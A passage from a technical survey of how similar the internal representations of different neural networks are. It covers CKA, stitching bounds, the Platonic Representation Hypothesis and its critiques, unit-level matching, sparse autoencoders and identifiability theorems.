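Kornblith and colleagues used the layer-matching test before Balogh and Jelasity applied it to stitching. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reports that CKA passed the test reliably in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, while several other scores failed. CKA did poorly on Balogh and Jelasity's small vision transformers, so its earlier success does not extend to every architecture.

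### What a score implies about readouts

Harvey and colleagues interpret CKA and CCA in terms of linear readouts. They choose a target, which is one number for each image, and fit a linear readout to each representation to predict it. They then measure how well the two readouts agree and average over many random targets. If they penalise large weights in the readout, the normalised average equals CKA. If they penalise large outputs instead, it equals the version of CCA that averages the squared correlations.

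In the earlier worked example with images A, B and C, tripling the first feature lowered CKA to 0.6. For the target (1, −1, 0), which separates A from B, the readout from the original features is (2, −2, 0) and the readout from the stretched ones is (18, −18, 0). For the target (1, 1, −2), which separates C from the others, both readouts are (6, 6, −12). Each readout is therefore an exact multiple of its target. The multiples are 2 and 6 for the original features and 18 and 6 for the stretched ones, and the cosine between (2, 6) and (18, 6) is 0.6. The low CKA comes entirely from how strongly each target appears, and a readout could compensate with larger weights. In CCA the multiples are all equal, so the score stays at 1.

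This interpretation supports using CKA when large weights are penalized or features are noisy, because a weakly expressed target is then harder to decode. But the average is over random targets, and a particular task may depend on a direction that barely affects that average. The layer that lost 99 of its 100 features is an extreme example.

The Procrustes distance is stricter. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small distance guarantees a small average difference between readouts, but the converse holds only for representations with a low participation ratio.

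### What a score implies about stitching

In *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) relate similarity scores to the stitching experiments. They use kernel alignment, which is CKA without the centring requirement. If the layers after the cut are linear, stitching amounts to linear probing. If those layers are nonlinear but amplify differences by at most a fixed factor, kernel alignment gives an upper bound on the error that stitching adds.

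High alignment limits the stitching error, but the error can also be small when alignment is low. Bansal and colleagues found small stitching penalties for networks whose CKA was as low as 0.35. The bound on stitching error may also be too loose to be useful if the later layers can greatly amplify small differences.

Insulla and colleagues also state that, with 95 per cent probability, the alignment measured on n images exceeds its true value by at most √((32/n) log 40), or 0.34 for 1,024 images. As stated, this bound cannot hold for all features, because two unrelated sets of 8,192 random features have a true alignment of 0 but score about 0.89 on 1,024 images. The bound must require a further condition, such as a limit on the effective number of dimensions.

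### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's view that visible things are shadows of ideal forms. In their main test, a vision model processed 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and a language model processed the captions. The researchers computed nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest value. Better language models had higher overlap with vision models.

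The best argument for the hypothesis is that neither network has seen the other's kind of data, so the agreement has to come from something that pictures and texts have in common. Huh and colleagues suggest that this shared property is how often things occur together. Suppose dogs appear in 10 per cent of scenes, leads in 2 per cent, and both in 1 per cent. If dogs and leads appeared independently, they would occur together in only 0.2 per cent of scenes, so they co-occur five times as often as expected by chance. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). Under some training objectives, an ideal network gives two things feature vectors whose dot product equals the PMI of those things plus a constant.

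Under that explanation, two networks that both reached this ideal for the same PMI table would have a CKA of 1, because centring would remove the constant and leave identical dot products. They would agree on distances as well as neighbours. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) doubt that real networks come close to the ideal, because PMI may differ between datasets, a few thousand features may be too few to reproduce a table covering billions of items, and the derivation does not obviously apply to language models. They also point out that Huh and colleagues themselves found only a "very weak trend" with CKA.

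### Subtracting chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated the experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which form 204 pairs. The number of features ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of images, so the chance level of CKA could differ greatly between models. More capable models tend to be wider, which can raise their scores by itself. They also tend to be deeper, which gives more pairs of layers to compare. A 24-layer network and a 32-layer network have 768 such pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of 50.

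To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the images of one model so that pictures no longer match their captions. They use the same shuffled order for all its layers, compute every pair again and record the highest score. After many repetitions, the threshold τ is the value that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed. The calibrated score is

max(0, (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)).

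A raw score of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60 becomes 0.25, while a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.33, so the pair with the lower raw score is further above chance.

Calibration lowered the correlation with language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for the Procrustes distance. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, as expected, because the chance level of overlap is only about 1 per cent and does not depend on width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which images are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and describe it as a weaker form of the Platonic one.

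The recalculation is convincing evidence against using raw CKA to show convergence in this setting. It weakens Huh and colleagues' argument less, because they relied mainly on nearest-neighbour overlap. The correlation of 0.45 is also still above zero, although the calibrated scores no longer rise systematically with model size.

Bangachev and colleagues object that real features are far from random numbers, so a theory of random tables may not explain why wider networks score higher. Wider networks may be able to represent more concepts separately, which would make them actually more similar. This objection applies more to the explanation than to the shuffling correction, because shuffling keeps each model's real features and breaks only the pairing between models.

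### From a thousand images to millions

The evidence that survived calibration is weak in a different way because it relies on each image's ten nearest neighbours among only 1,024 images. If the set contains only a few cars, both models will list the other cars as neighbours of a car, whatever else they encode. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million items. With more cars to choose from, the two models may select different neighbours. For example, the vision model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

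For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap with k = 10 fell from 0.135 on the original set to 0.008 on 15 million items. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001, or about one match among all the queries. Koepke and colleagues report that most of the matches left in the large sets are near-duplicates that their filter missed.

The overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million items, so a comparison with chance cannot show whether the agreement is close. (Koepke and colleagues give a factor of about 800, which fits the chance level for one million items.) A comparison with other models is more informative. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same large sets, so adding candidates does not by itself eliminate agreement.

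When k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, was kept at 1 per cent of the set, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the set grew. The trend with language ability also depended on k. On a million items, it disappeared at k = 10 and returned at k = 10,000. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not the fine arrangement within them, and that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found was actually coarse.

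One defence of the hypothesis is that a caption rarely mentions the pose of a car, so no language model could order cars by pose. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had a model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. They measured agreement between vision and language models with CKA and with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the ranks of all distances between images. Agreement increased with caption length only up to 100 to 250 words. CKA between vision and language models then reached 83 to 92 per cent of its value between vision models, but RSA reached only 51 to 58 per cent. Language models agreed closely with one another at every length, so they did not simply fail to process the long captions, though this agreement does not prove that they encode the visual details.

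It is less clear that the disagreement lies within categories. When Koepke and colleagues computed RSA separately within each ImageNet category, it reached 77 to 85 per cent of the value for vision models. For distances between category averages, it was 0.79, or 84 per cent of the lowest value for a vision pair. By this measure, agreement within categories is not clearly worse than agreement between them, so the much lower figure for all distances together needs another explanation.

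### Shared attributes

Bangachev and colleagues suggest why networks might agree on neighbours but disagree on distances. They assume that every image or text has a small set of attributes, and that a network represents each image or text as a weighted sum of one direction per attribute, plus noise. The attributes are the same for all networks, but the weights and directions differ.

Suppose one picture shows a dog on grass with a ball, a second shows a dog on grass, and a third shows a car. Suppose also that two networks represent each attribute as a direction perpendicular to the others. In a network that gives every attribute weight 1, the dot product of the first picture with the second is 2. In a network that gives "dog" weight 2 and the other attributes weight 1, it is 5. The dot product of the first picture with the third is 0 in both networks. The first picture is therefore more similar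 to the second than to the third in both networks, but the similarity scores differ.

Bangachev and colleagues looked for the attributes by training sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each feature vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary had 16,384 entries, and each item could use between 32 and 128 of them. Nearest-neighbour overlap was usually higher for these sparse descriptions than for the original features, especially between vision and language models. Subtracting each model's average feature vector also raised the overlap for every pair.

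The higher overlap fits the theory, but other kinds of compression might raise it too. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) kept only the directions of largest variance, up to 40 per cent of the total, and found that the overlap stayed the same or rose slightly for most models. Part of the gain from sparse descriptions may therefore come from discarding noise.

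A separate experiment supports the idea that noise limits agreement. Bangachev and colleagues compared how language models and text-embedding models represent single English words. Agreement was higher for common words and fell roughly in line with increases in 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. Sampling error also scales with 1/√f, so a word that appears a quarter as often would have twice the noise. The pattern held when they used only words of one type or only words that the models process as a single unit.

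### Relations and distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local score that uses only the identity of neighbours with global scores that use numerical distances. These scores differ both in scope and in their use of distances, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two differences by using a global score that does not compare numerical distances. The score is based on each representation's minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n images with the smallest total length. It is the share of links that the two trees have in common.

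After calibration, this overlap was above chance for each of the same 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that networks also converge on global relations. But a minimum spanning tree always links each image to its nearest neighbour, so these links make up at least half of the tree. The score therefore partly measures local relations, which may explain much of its rank correlation of 0.968 with nearest-neighbour overlap.

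They then required the distances to match as well. Each shared link counts with the weight

w = exp(−|log D − log D′| / t),

where D and D′ are its lengths in the two representations, each divided by the 90th percentile of that representation's distances, and a smaller t is stricter. For lengths that differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 with t = 1, 0.39 with t = 0.1 and almost zero with t = 0.01.

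| Strictness | Local score retained | Global score retained |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| t = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| t = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall, because a stricter rule can only lower the weights. More importantly, the rise with model size also flattened at both scales. Better models agree more on which images belong together, but this improvement is much weaker when the distances have to match closely. You et al. found the same pattern with cosine similarity instead of distance, and for video and text. This is evidence against the exact form of the PMI explanation, which predicts that distances converge too.

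### Newer models and cleaner captions

The most directly testable prediction of the hypothesis is that the trend will continue. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to the language models in the original experiment and used it to predict how well stronger, newer models would agree with DINOv2. For tests of knowledge and reasoning, R² ranged from −1.75 to −0.58, so the line predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than their average would have. For two measures closer to predicting the next word, R² was 0.30 and 0.49, so the trend partly continued.

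Herbst and colleagues suspected that the captions were affecting the results, because those from Wikipedia are short and often contain little information about the picture. The researchers compared 21 language models with DINOv3, using 1,024 image-caption pairs from each of several datasets, and correlated the overlap with the language models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
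|---|---|
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, cut to a tenth of the length | 0.59 |

The shortened captions show that length is not the main reason for the stronger trend. Herbst and colleagues attribute it to clean, informative text, although the datasets also differ in their pictures. On DOCCI, the correlation was 0.73 for a science test and not significant for an arithmetic test. Many of the 21 models belong to the same families and so are not independent, which means the p-values overstate how certain the correlations are.

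The level of agreement is harder to interpret than the trend. On clean captions, separately trained vision and language models reached an overlap above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Their overlap was also higher than that of CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned from images and captions together. But CLIP is trained to place a picture close to its own caption, and the overlap score is calculated without comparing pictures and captions directly. A pair of models with a higher overlap therefore isn't necessarily better at finding the right caption.

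### Disagreements about data and about definitions

The disagreement about newer models is partly about data, but the two groups also asked different questions. Koepke and colleagues asked whether newer models lie on an old trend line, while Herbst and colleagues asked whether better models agree more within a set of mostly recent ones. The trend could continue with a gentler slope, so that newer models fall off the old line but better models still agree more. Caption quality clearly matters too, and nobody has yet combined clean captions with a dense set of images. Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pairs throughout, so their results concern the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept. An experiment with a million well-described photographs could settle whether better models also agree more on fine detail.

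The disagreement is over what "local" and "global" should mean. There is little dispute about how the overlap changes as the image set grows. Herbst and colleagues cite both its decline at fixed k and its stability at a fixed percentage, and the question is which of these "local" should refer to. "Global" involves distances as Gröger and colleagues use it, but not as You and colleagues do.

"Converging" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that agreement rises with ability or that representations approach a common endpoint. Agreement can rise even if a gap always remains, and Koepke and colleagues mainly dispute the common endpoint. There is good evidence that agreement on broad relations rises, at least for the older models and for clean captions. The evidence for a common endpoint is weak, because distances agree poorly and vision models still resemble one another much more than they resemble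 language models.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that the convergence hypothesis holds only "up to some transform", which can be specified in various ways. As with equivalence, whether two representations count as converging depends on which maps are allowed. Allowing any one-to-one map would make the hypothesis trivial, but if only rotations and uniform scaling are allowed, agreement on neighbours is not enough to establish convergence.

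Two objections concern what the networks are supposed to converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that Huh and colleagues name a probability distribution over events, which is not a representation and so cannot be what representations converge to. The PMI table partly answers this objection, because one can compute it from the distribution and compare it with dot products between features. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a problem that a better table would not solve. In the earlier example of cows that always stand on grass, even if two networks agree perfectly on every score, the scores cannot determine whether either represents cows, grass or the combination.

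## Equivalence of single features

Linear maps, stitching and similarity scores all compare whole layers. They can show that two layers carry the same information, but not that a particular unit in one layer, such as a channel that responds to fur, has a counterpart in the other. Whether units correspond matters to anyone who explains networks unit by unit, because a catalogue of one network's units is of little use for understanding another network whose units do not match them.

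Take again a layer with two independent units, a and b, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a second layer that rotates them by 45 degrees:

u = (a + b)/√2, v = (a − b)/√2.

The two layers are equivalent under orthogonal maps, so they are identical according to CCA, CKA and the Procrustes distance. Yet a correlates with u at only 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and no other pair of units across the layers correlates more strongly. If a responds to fur and b to wheels, then u responds to both, and no unit in the second layer detects fur alone. More generally, if each unit of the second layer combines n independent units of the first in equal amounts, the best correlation is 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 units.

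Training might still favour some rotations over others, because ReLU treats the unit axes differently from other directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that activations cluster around the directions that an activation function treats differently, and that the clusters move to new directions when the function changes. But two networks could both use their unit axes to represent different patterns.

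### Matching units one to one

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made an early attempt to match units directly in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four networks similar to AlexNet on ImageNet from different random starts, and all four reached between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent accuracy. They then correlated the activations of each unit in one network with those of every unit in the same layer of another, over the validation images and all grid positions.

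They then paired the units in two ways. The first pairs each unit with the unit in the other network that correlates with it most, even if several units share a partner. The second uses each partner only once and maximises the total correlation, which can give some units a poor match. For example, if one network uses six units for faces and the other uses five, the sixth gets an almost unrelated partner.

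Li and colleagues also trained a 1×1 convolution to predict one network's units from the other's, with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. A stronger penalty sets more weights to zero, so each prediction relies on fewer units.

| Layer | Units without a partner above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Error, mild penalty | Error, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.517 |
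| 2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.477 |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard. The rotated unit u would count as a partner for a. A unit that mixes three independent units equally would also count as a partner for each of them, with a correlation of 0.58. The 83 per cent of first-layer units that have a partner therefore include some that only partly match it. The 92 per cent of layer 4 units without a partner are stronger evidence, because they fail to meet even this lenient standard. Matching by mutual information instead of correlation gave similar results.

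In the first two layers, many units with no one-to-one counterpart in the other network are mixtures of a few of its units. Predicting a unit took an average of 4.7 units in layer 1, with a moderate loss of accuracy, and 2.5 in layer 2, with a small loss. From layer 3 on, even the map without a penalty did little better than the one with the strongest penalty, which presumably predicts hardly more than the average. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different features or the map had failed to train properly. Training was probably part of the problem, because a mild penalty lowered the error in every layer.

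### Matching groups of units

In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) compared groups of units. A group X in one network matches a group Y in the other if weighted sums of the units in Y approximate every unit in X, and vice versa. The error for each unit may be at most a fraction ε of the norm of that unit's activation vector. In the rotated example, {a, b} matches {u, v} exactly, although no single unit matches another.

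Wang and colleagues call a match simple if it is not a union of smaller matches. If most simple matches contain one unit from each network, the networks correspond unit by unit. If simple matches are large, the networks correspond only in what groups of units encode jointly. An algorithm finds the largest match by starting with both complete layers and repeatedly removing every unit that the other network's remaining units cannot predict, until there are none left to remove. The score is the share of units that remain.

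Wang and colleagues trained networks from five random starts for each setting, including ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and VGG16 on ImageNet. In most convolutional layers the score was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero. Layers near the input and some near the output scored higher, which they attribute to the shared images and labels. Even in these layers, they found few small simple matches.

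The fixed threshold makes this test severe. If we add noise to v in the rotated example, with half v's standard deviation, the first layer explains only 80 per cent of the noisy unit's variance. With ε = 0.4, a prediction must explain at least 84 per cent, so the algorithm removes the noisy unit. The remaining unit u explains only half the variance of a and of b, so the algorithm removes both, which leaves no units to predict u. The score is 0, although each layer initially explained at least 80 per cent of the variance of every unit in the other.

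Wang and colleagues themselves asked whether their measure was at fault. *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (Johnson, 2019) argues that it is, because two layers with no match may still span isomorphic spaces. But any two spaces of the same dimension are isomorphic, so by this standard a unit that detects cats would be equivalent to one that outputs random numbers. Johnson's worked example doesn't support the argument either, because the stated weights and inputs don't produce the listed activations.

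### More patterns than units

A more recent explanation for poor matches is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more patterns than it has units by spreading each pattern over several of them. This works if few patterns occur at once. Suppose two layers with two units each represent four patterns, only one of which is present in any image:

| Pattern in the image | First layer | Second layer |
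|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Wheels | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Leaves | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Text | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Both layers identify the pattern perfectly. But fur and leaves are opposite each other in the first layer and at right angles in the second, and a linear map must send opposite points to opposite points. If the four patterns are equally common, the best linear map explains only half the variance. Unlike a rotation, superposition can therefore lower linear scores too.

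Describing each layer by its patterns solves this problem. A sparse autoencoder with four dictionary entries could turn both layers' activations into the same lists, each with a single 1 for the pattern that is present. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) proves that the two layers' entries match perfectly, up to order and sign, under three conditions. The patterns must be sparse enough, the weights that mix them must keep different sparse combinations distinguishable, and the method must recover the patterns exactly.

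Trained autoencoders only approximate this. Longon and colleagues tested them on small networks with 8, 16 or 32 units that had to encode 64 patterns. With 32 units, two networks from different random starts both represented nearly all the patterns, but almost no unit in one network combined them in the same way as a unit in the other. Comparing autoencoder entries instead of units raised the matching score considerably for networks with 16 and 32 units. It lowered the score for networks with 8 units, perhaps because they had few patterns in common.

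They found similar gains in the deep layers of image classifiers trained on ImageNet from different random starts. Linear regression also improved, but only when it used one network's dictionary entries to predict the other network's original units. This may be because, as in the four-pattern example, a weighted sum of pattern indicators can produce any of the units, but no weighted sum of two units can produce four separate indicators.

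Some single units recur across networks. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites Khosla and others (2024), who found aligned responses in single units of networks and brains. It also cites early-layer units that, like cells in the visual cortex, respond to stripes of a particular orientation. This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, who found the most partners in the first layer. Such units may be rare elsewhere. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) cites a study of five GPT-2 language models in which only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons met the study's criterion for universality.

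### One dictionary for several models

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, train a single dictionary on several vision models at once. They used the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each model i has its own encoder, which turns its features into a list z of 6,144 entries, and its own decoder matrix D:

z = TopK(Wᵢ(φᵢ(x) − bᵢ)), φⱼ(x) ≈ Dⱼz for every model j.

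TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. At each training step, one randomly chosen model encodes a batch of images, and the resulting list has to reconstruct the features of all three models. Each entry therefore comes to represent the same pattern in all three models, as far as their features allow.

Thasarathan and colleagues measure sharing in three ways:

- Cross-model R² is the share of one model's variance that the dictionary reconstructs from another model's features. It was positive for every pair, though lower than when a model reconstructed itself.
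- Firing entropy compares how often an entry is active in each model. It is 1 if the entry is equally active in all three, log 2/log 3 ≈ 0.63 if it is equally active in two and silent in the third, and 0 if only one model uses it. Over 1,000 entries were close to 1, and a second group lay around 0.6.
- The co-firing proportion is the share of an entry's activations in one model that coincide with activations in both others. For roughly the 100 most important entries it was between 50 and 80 per cent. The average was 34 per cent for SigLIP, 33 for the supervised transformer and 27 for DINOv2.

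Co-firing is the stricter of the two activity measures. An entry that is active on 1,000 image patches in each of the three models has an entropy of 1 even if the three sets of patches don't overlap.

The paper also concludes that the most important entries are the most widely shared, based on a correlation of 0.63 between an entry's importance and its number of co-firings. The correlation rises to 0.89 for entries with more than 1,000 co-firings. Part of the correlation comes from how importance is calculated. The score uses an entry's average activation, and an entry that is rarely active has both a low average and few chances to co-fire, whether or not the models share it.

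A few entries were active mainly for one model. Those specific to DINOv2 responded to converging perspective lines, tilted views, depth cues and the corners of box-like objects. Some of SigLIP's responded both to an object and to its written name or other related text. These differences are consistent with the models' training, since DINOv2 learns to relate different crops of an image and SigLIP learns from captions. But SigLIP may still encode what an entry represents even if that entry is inactive for it. Training a probe for perspective lines on both models would test this more directly.

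### Does the joint dictionary create the match?

The training objective rewards entries that work for all the models, so some of the correspondence may come from the dictionary rather than from the models. One model's encoder followed by another's decoder is a map between their features, much like a stitching map trained by direct matching. If cows always stand on grass, as in the earlier example, one entry could track cows in SigLIP and grass in DINOv2 and still fire on exactly the same images in both.

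Thasarathan and colleagues computed their scores on images outside the training set, so the models' features do predict one another to some extent. It is less certain that the shared entries are features each model has on its own. To check, they trained a separate dictionary for each model and looked for counterparts to the joint entries, counting a pair as a match if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.5. Only 23 per cent of the entries had a match for SigLIP, 26 per cent for DINOv2 and 38 per cent for the supervised transformer, while random vectors produced no matches.

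The paper takes the unmatched entries as evidence that joint training finds patterns that separate training misses. They could equally be compromises that suit three models without describing any of them well. The mismatches could also come from random starts, since two dictionaries trained on the same model may differ. Training a second separate dictionary for each model would show how much disagreement random starts alone produce. The entries that co-fired most were more likely to have a match, so they are the best candidates for features that the models share. A stricter procedure is to train every dictionary separately and match the entries afterwards, as Longon and colleagues did for pairs of networks.

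### When equal outputs imply a linear map

Theory offers another way to ask whether networks must learn the same features. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that assign probabilities through dot products:

p(y | x) = exp(φ(x)·w_y) / (the sum of exp(φ(x)·w_y′) over all classes y′).

Here φ(x) is the vector of M features from the last layer, and w_y is a learned vector for class y. Standard classifiers have this form, as do many language models and some self-supervised vision models. Suppose two such models, φ with w and φ′ with w′, give exactly the same probabilities for every image.

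1. The ratio of the probabilities of any class y and a reference class 0 is then the same in both models. Taking logarithms gives (w_y − w₀)·φ(x) = (w′_y − w′₀)·φ′(x).
2. Choose M classes besides the reference and write their difference vectors as the columns of matrices L and L′. The M equations become Lᵀφ(x) = L′ᵀφ′(x).
3. If both matrices are invertible, φ′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀφ(x), so one invertible linear map relates the features for every image.

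The matrices can be invertible only if there are at least M + 1 classes, where M is the number of features. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a vision transformer with 768 features can meet this condition, but ResNet-50, with 2,048, cannot. ResNet-50's class vectors have at most 999 independent differences, so at least 1,049 independent directions in its feature space have no effect on the probabilities. Two networks with identical outputs may differ in any way along those directions.

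Even when the theorem applies, it does not show that single units in the two representations match, because rotating the features and the class vectors together by 45 degrees leaves every dot product the same. The theorem also does not show that the features correspond to the true causes of the image. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) emphasizes this distinction between relating two learned representations to each other and relating a learned representation to the factors behind the data.

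Real networks never have exactly equal outputs, so Roeder and colleagues tested how closely the conclusion holds for them. For self-supervised networks on CIFAR-10, linear similarity rose with training time, the amount of data and the size of the network. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more similar to one another than three earlier layers were. This comparison goes beyond the theorem, because the four models have different numbers of features.

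### Nearly equal outputs

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the conclusion can fail completely when outputs are only almost equal. The construction resembles the four-pattern example if the patterns are treated as classes and each class vector has length ρ and points in the same direction as its class's features. The two models then differ only in which classes lie opposite each other.

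| Length ρ | Probability of the correct class | Divergence between the models | Variance a linear map explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.13 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 50% |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence shrinks towards zero as ρ grows, but the features never change. The divergence weights each class by its probability, so disagreements about unlikely classes barely affect it. For a picture of fur, one model assigns leaves a far lower probability than wheels, and the other does the reverse. These probabilities are tiny, but they determine where the classes lie in feature space. The earlier theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes exact equality, which would require the tiny probabilities to agree too. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while CCA stayed near zero.

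They looked for the same effect in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with only two features in the last layer. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network, and between cars and horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a CCA of only 0.55. The divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly identical even though they performed similarly. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also restricts which classes can be neighbours, which may not happen in a layer with hundreds of features.

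Closeness does carry over if one measures it by log-probabilities, which give unlikely classes their full weight. The main part of Nielsen and colleagues' distance is

the largest value, over classes y, of sd[log p(y | x)/s_y − log p′(y | x)/s′_y].

The standard deviation is taken over images, and s_y is the standard deviation of log p(y | x) − log p(0 | x), where 0 is again the reference class. The full distance includes a similar term that compares classes within each image. If the full distance is at most ε, then a measure of how far the features are from being linearly related is at most 2Mε.

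The guarantee requires the difference vectors to be independent for every choice of M classes from a set that leaves out only one class, and a similar condition applies to the features of the images. It also requires the log-probability ratios to vary and certain covariance matrices to be invertible. The bound is loose. Dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two features and about 0.00065 for 768. The two CIFAR-10 networks were 1.55 apart, far outside this range.

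In simpler simulations with two features, wider networks had more similar features and outputs that were closer by this distance, even where the bound was uninformative. Greater width may therefore make networks agree more even where the theorem doesn't guarantee it. All these results concern the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for earlier layers as an open problem, so there is no comparable guarantee for the middle layers, where Li and colleagues found the fewest matching units.
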